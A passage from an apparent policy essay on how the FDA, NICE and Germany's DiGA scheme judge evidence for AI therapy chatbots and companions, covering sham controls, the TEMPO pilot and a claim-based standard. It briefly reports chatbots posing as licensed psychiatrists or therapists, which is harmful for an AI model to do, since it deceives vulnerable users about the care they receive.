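|---|---|---|
| NICE, low back pain, 2009 | Up to 10 sessions | Usual care |
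| NICE, low back pain, 2016 | Do not offer | Sham |
| Medicare, chronic low back pain, 2020 | Up to 12 sessions, and 8 more for patients who improve | Usual care, in effect |
| NICE, chronic primary pain, 2021 | One course, with a cap on staff time | Both |

Each ruling is defensible, because the two comparisons test different things. But NICE changed which comparison it relied on between two guidelines on the same condition, so a trial that would have satisfied it in 2009 could fail in 2016. Regulators of chatbots can avoid this by announcing, before companies run their trials, which comparison they will base their decision on.

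### Which chatbots the FDA reviews

Many chatbots in the United States never reach FDA review. The FDA reviews software that is a medical device, which generally means that its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. According to the FDA's briefing paper for its advisers, the agency can infer this intention from the company's claims, the product's design or how the company distributes it.

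Since 2016, US law has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease from the definition of a medical device. FDA's latest guidance on such products, *General Wellness* (2026), also covers low-risk devices. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists claims the agency treats as general wellness, including promoting relaxation, managing stress and improving the flow of qi. A company can therefore claim that a low-risk product improves the flow of qi without showing the FDA that it works, even though qi is the part of acupuncture theory that trials have most clearly undermined.

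| Purpose of the software | Example | FDA review of its benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy lifestyle, unrelated to disease | A relaxation app | None, because it isn't a device |
| Low-risk help with a diagnosed condition | An app offering a coping "skill of the day" | None, because the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules |
| Treating a disorder | Rejoyn | Required before sale |

Most AI companions avoid FDA review because their makers sell friendship rather than treatment. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic illnesses, asked the FDA to regulate them as medical devices anyway. She described one companion that addresses social anxiety, a recognized disorder, and whose maker says it can help calm anxiety. The FDA can look beyond a company's slogans, so it may already have grounds to act in such a case.

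The current line between medical and wellness claims also discourages research. A company that runs a good trial and claims its chatbot treats depression has to go through FDA review, while a competitor can sell a nearly identical chatbot for "stress" with no trial.

States and courts are filling part of the regulatory gap. According to the law firm Steptoe, Illinois banned therapy by AI in August 2025 and Rhode Island followed in June 2026. Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots posed as licensed psychiatrists. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, has ordered seven companies whose chatbots act as companions to hand over information. These measures may prevent harm and false claims, but a chatbot that complies with all of them may still fail to reduce loneliness.

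### What the FDA's advisers heard

In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how to judge a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on generally available AI tools, so AI companions came up mainly when members of the public raised them.

FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the committee thought waitlists "may not be ideal controls". The official minutes, FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), record support for stronger comparators and for trials that exclude as few patients as possible. Members also wanted to know how often a chatbot misses signs of danger. In addition to PHQ-9 scores, they asked for functional outcomes, such as whether patients can work, study and look after themselves.

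Pamela Scott, who oversees psychiatric devices at the FDA, asked the committee what an ideal sham for a chatbot would look like. *A New Mental Health Rx?* (McKay, 2025) reports that the discussion produced no firm answers. John Torous, a psychiatrist on the committee, suggested comparing a therapy chatbot with a bot that talks about the weather, or with a mindfulness app. The weather bot comes close to a sham that avoids personal topics, but a mindfulness app is an active control.

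Outside speakers disagreed about how much proof to require. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a well-being chatbot called Ash, argued that such products are low-risk and that existing rules deal with the main dangers. He told Torous that Ash repeatedly reminds users that it cannot diagnose them and that they should also seek professional care.

Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, replied in effect that the distinction between wellness and treatment does not hold in practice, because someone with mild problems can quickly reach a crisis and people who avoid therapy may ignore warnings to seek it. She also opposed the FDA's 510(k) pathway for these products, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. She wanted randomized trials through the pathways for novel or high-risk devices. Her objection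 to 510(k) has some force, because Rejoyn used that pathway after missing its primary endpoint against a sham.

In *Testimony to FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee*, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen asked for well-powered randomized trials with "robust comparator arms" and for default classification in the highest risk class. He also reminded the agency that its main job is to judge safety and effectiveness, not to promote innovation.

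Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built Therabot, warned against rigid rules that tie a chatbot to one diagnosis or require a prescription. Many patients have several conditions, and many already use general chatbots that nobody has tested as therapy. Both points are fair, but neither justifies a weak control. Therabot's own randomized trial used a waitlist, so requiring only "a randomized trial" would leave the main dispute unresolved.

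### The discussion paper and the authorizations so far

The FDA then asked for opinions again in August 2026, when it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither guidance nor a proposed policy. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments.

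Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes how the FDA proposes to sort products by risk. Risk rises with how strongly the software directs people or acts by itself, and with how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA doesn't propose a separate standard of evidence for generative AI, but it asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold if the company monitored it closely afterward. It also leaves open which chatbots count as devices.

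This way of measuring risk could overlook a chatbot that never gives a dangerous answer but doesn't help. A depressed patient could spend months on it instead of getting treatment that works. The FDA recognizes this danger in its rules for therapy software. Scott (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, lists "ineffective treatment, leading to worsening condition" as a risk that companies must address with clinical data.

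Monitoring after sale can't replace those data. It can reveal missed crises or worsening replies. But if users' PHQ-9 scores fall, monitoring without a control group can't show whether the chatbot was responsible. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), an analysis by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, describes five ways of confirming a device's performance discussed by the FDA, including replaying old cases, having clinicians grade replies, and running a prospective trial. Only a prospective trial with a suitable control would show whether the chatbot helped patients.

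The FDA had not authorized any generative AI product for a mental health condition by late September 2026. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, found none among the 1,614 entries on the agency's list of AI-enabled devices. An app company owns Moen's tracker, which omits the August discussion paper, but its count agrees with the other accounts.

Two clearances came close to covering an AI therapy app. One was for UpDoc, which Steptoe describes as a diabetes app in which a language model talks to patients while a fixed algorithm calculates their insulin doses. The other was for Motivista, a prescription app that treats symptoms of schizophrenia such as loss of motivation but is not a conversational AI. Kuntz (2026) reports in *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista* that a phase 3 trial supported the app.

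### Selling first and gathering evidence later

An AI therapy service can reach American patients through a pilot called TEMPO. For selected products, the FDA agrees not to enforce the requirement for authorization before sale while the company collects data from ordinary use. MedTech Dive reports that the first four participants include two mental health companies, SonderMind and Limbic.

Limbic's Unpacked is a voice agent that delivers CBT in 20-minute telephone calls to Medicare patients with depression or anxiety. Clinicians employed by Limbic supervise it, and Innolitics notes that it excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or eating disorders. These are sensible precautions for a new treatment, but because of the exclusions, its results will provide little evidence about the patients at greatest risk.

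Innolitics infers from Unpacked's selection for the FDA's TEMPO pilot that the agency considers the clinical evidence sufficient for Unpacked to go on the market. That inference could mislead patients. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether devices in the pilot are effective. Companies need only support "a reasonable expectation" of benefit, according to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*. The best-known study of Limbic's technology had clinicians grade transcripts and did not test whether patients recovered.

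The FDA asks TEMPO companies for performance goals and a statistical plan, but its published requirements don't mention a control group. Medicare could make this worse by paying for recoveries that a service didn't cause. ACCESS, the Medicare payment scheme linked to TEMPO, pays in full only when patients measurably improve (Morgan Lewis, 2025), but many people with depression recover within months without treatment. A useless service could therefore collect some payments, depending on where Medicare sets the target.

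Medicare could fix much of this with a stepped-wedge trial, in which every clinic eventually offers the service but chance decides which clinics start first. Researchers would then compare patients at clinics that have started with patients at clinics that haven't. This comparison would account for natural recovery but not for patients' expectation of benefit. The FDA expects companies to apply for full authorization, and it should ask for a stronger control when they do.

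TEMPO companies may also ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review. The agency should refuse such requests for AI therapy, because patients ought to know that they are helping to test whether the service works.

### What Germany and Britain accept

Since 2020, Germany has let apps onto the market before their evidence is complete. Under its DiGA scheme, doctors can prescribe apps from an official list and public health insurers must pay for them. To get an app listed, a company has to show that it has a medical benefit or improves how patients manage their illness and care. A company that doesn't yet have this evidence can get a provisional listing for a year, with a possible extension, but must then produce a comparative study or have its app removed from the list.

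Under Germany's rules, the comparison should reflect ordinary care. Depending on the condition, the control group may get no treatment, the usual treatment without the app, or another listed app. The rules don't require a sham, and companies have got mental health apps listed using trials against waitlists or usual care. This approach therefore resembles Medicare's on acupuncture, but it has the advantage of a deadline.

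In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides whether a mental health app is a medical device, based on its purpose and function, and oversees its safety and performance. NICE then advises the National Health Service on whether to use it. For software that treats a condition, NICE looks for a comparison with relevant existing care. In 2023 it recommended using several digital therapies for depression and anxiety alongside trained staff while researchers gathered more evidence.

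| Body | Usual comparison | Sham required? | Use before the evidence is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, ordinary review | Sham or active control | Typical but not fixed | No |
| FDA, TEMPO | None specified | No | Yes |
| Germany, DiGA | Ordinary care | No | Yes, with a deadline |
| NICE, digital therapies | Existing care | No | Yes, for selected products |

NICE rejected acupuncture for back pain because it didn't clearly beat a sham, yet it doesn't routinely ask digital therapies to beat one. This difference is partly reasonable, since CBT has a stronger record than acupuncture and a more plausible explanation of how it works. But CBT's record doesn't show that delivering it through a chatbot adds any benefit over a workbook.

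### A standard tied to the claim

The amount of evidence regulators require should depend on what a company claims its product will do. A company should have to prove that its chatbot relieves depression if it sells the chatbot as a treatment for depression, but not if it sells it for amusement.

| Claim | Evidence of benefit | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit to health or well-being | None | Monitoring for harm |
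| Improves well-being, such as by reducing loneliness | Randomized trial with an active control and measured expectations | Monitoring for harm, and a result that lasts beyond the chat |
| Treats a disorder | Randomized trial with a sham or a justified alternative | Monitoring for harm, functional outcomes and a usual-care group |

Regulators would have to define "claim" broadly enough to cover app-store descriptions, advertisements, paid endorsements and what the chatbot tells users. Researchers at the FDA meeting showed a companion that told a user it was a licensed human therapist. A company should have to meet the standard for treatment even if the claim comes from its chatbot rather than its marketing.

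Companies that claim no benefit for their chatbots would report missed crises, compulsive use and serious incidents to a regulator, and let independent researchers test the chatbots. Counting incidents isn't enough to show whether companions cause harm, because people in distress may be more likely to use them. Companies should also randomly assign new features and compare what happens to users with and without them.

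Large companies can use this method to detect harms too rare for an ordinary trial to detect. Suppose one user in 1,000 is admitted to a psychiatric hospital each year, and a new feature raises this to 1.5 in 1,000. Researchers would need about 78,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A popular companion app might have enough users, if they agreed to share the necessary health data.

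For trials of well-being, regulators should generally ask for an active control such as journaling rather than a sham, because a friendly conversation is often the product itself. The company should measure participants' expectations and, if possible, choose a control that raises similar ones. If expectations still differ between groups, the company should disclose this next to the result.

Advertisements should state the difference between the trial groups, such as "2 points less lonely than people who kept a journal". Regulators should ban advertisements that give only before-and-after percentages, because these include recovery that would have happened without the product. In the United States, the FTC could enforce much of this under truth-in-advertising law, without the FDA having to treat every companion as a medical device.

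**Treatment.** Before the trial, the company would name its app's active ingredient and submit its sham for approval. The trial would also include a usual-care group. This would avoid the confusion over acupuncture, provided the regulator also said in advance how it would interpret a tie between the app and the sham.

A reasonable rule would be to refuse the treatment claim if the product and an agreed sham were equivalent, even if both beat usual care. The company could still make a well-being claim if it met that standard. This rule might keep a helpful product from some patients, since a sham that seemed inert may turn out to be active. But the company would have agreed to the sham beforehand, and it could run a new trial to test a different ingredient. Without such a rule, any company could explain away a tie by calling its sham a treatment.

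Some companies will have good reasons not to use a sham. Their pilot may show that users recognize every version that lacks the ingredient, or the patients may be too ill to go without a proven treatment. They could then compare the chatbot with that treatment, as long as the trial also showed that the treatment worked in these patients. In the Kai trial, for example, group therapy did not reduce anxiety, so matching it would not show that a chatbot did. Companies could also remove one component at a time. Regulators should never accept a waitlist as the only control for a treatment claim.

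Functional outcomes, such as days worked in the last month, would also guard against biased symptom reports. People may report fewer symptoms out of politeness or hope, but these motives are less likely to distort their count of days worked. Function changes slowly, so regulators might accept a trial in which it improved only slightly, but not one in which it got worse.

### Cost, delay and changing models

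Small developers told the FDA committee that regulation already costs them too much. Recruiting enough people for a sham-controlled trial would add to that cost. But under a claim-based standard, only companies that want to sell their product as a treatment would have to pay for such a trial.

Public funders could cut costs by organizing shared trials. Five companies that each need 400 people for their product and 400 for a sham would have to recruit 4,000 people for separate trials, but only 2,400 if they shared one sham group. The products would have to run in a common interface for the sham to match them all, so shared trials would suit text chatbots better than apps with elaborate designs.

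Delay is the more serious objection. While a purpose-built therapy chatbot waits for approval, people who can't find a therapist will go on confiding in general assistants, and some may come to harm that the chatbot would have prevented. Regulators should allow limited early use under supervision, as TEMPO and DiGA do, but with random assignment and a fixed end date. A company that hadn't produced a controlled result by then would have to stop making its therapeutic claim.

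Early use also creates pressure to keep a product that patients have come to rely on, whatever the trial finds. Regulators could limit this pressure by capping the number of patients and telling them from the start that the service may close.

Developers update models faster than researchers can finish trials. Zuckerman told the committee that evaluating constantly changing systems is nearly impossible, while Jacobson proposed that developers test their own updates and the FDA audit how they test them. The FDA's existing predetermined change control plans, in which a company describes future changes and their limits before authorization, could support Jacobson's approach.

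For a therapy chatbot, the plan should require more than a check on the quality of its replies. Before a major update, the company could randomly assign users to the new or old version and compare their symptoms. The comparison should always include the version from the original trial. Otherwise, if the test allows each update to be 0.05 standard deviations worse than the last, four updates might wipe out an advantage of 0.2 even though each one passed.

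Ruling out a loss of 0.05 takes about 6,300 people per version. Large companies could manage this, but small ones would have to update less often or accept a new trial every few years. They would also need access to the old model, which their supplier may have retired. A company that can't get this access should have to repeat the trial for any change that could plausibly affect treatment, and meanwhile tell patients that the evidence comes from an earlier version.
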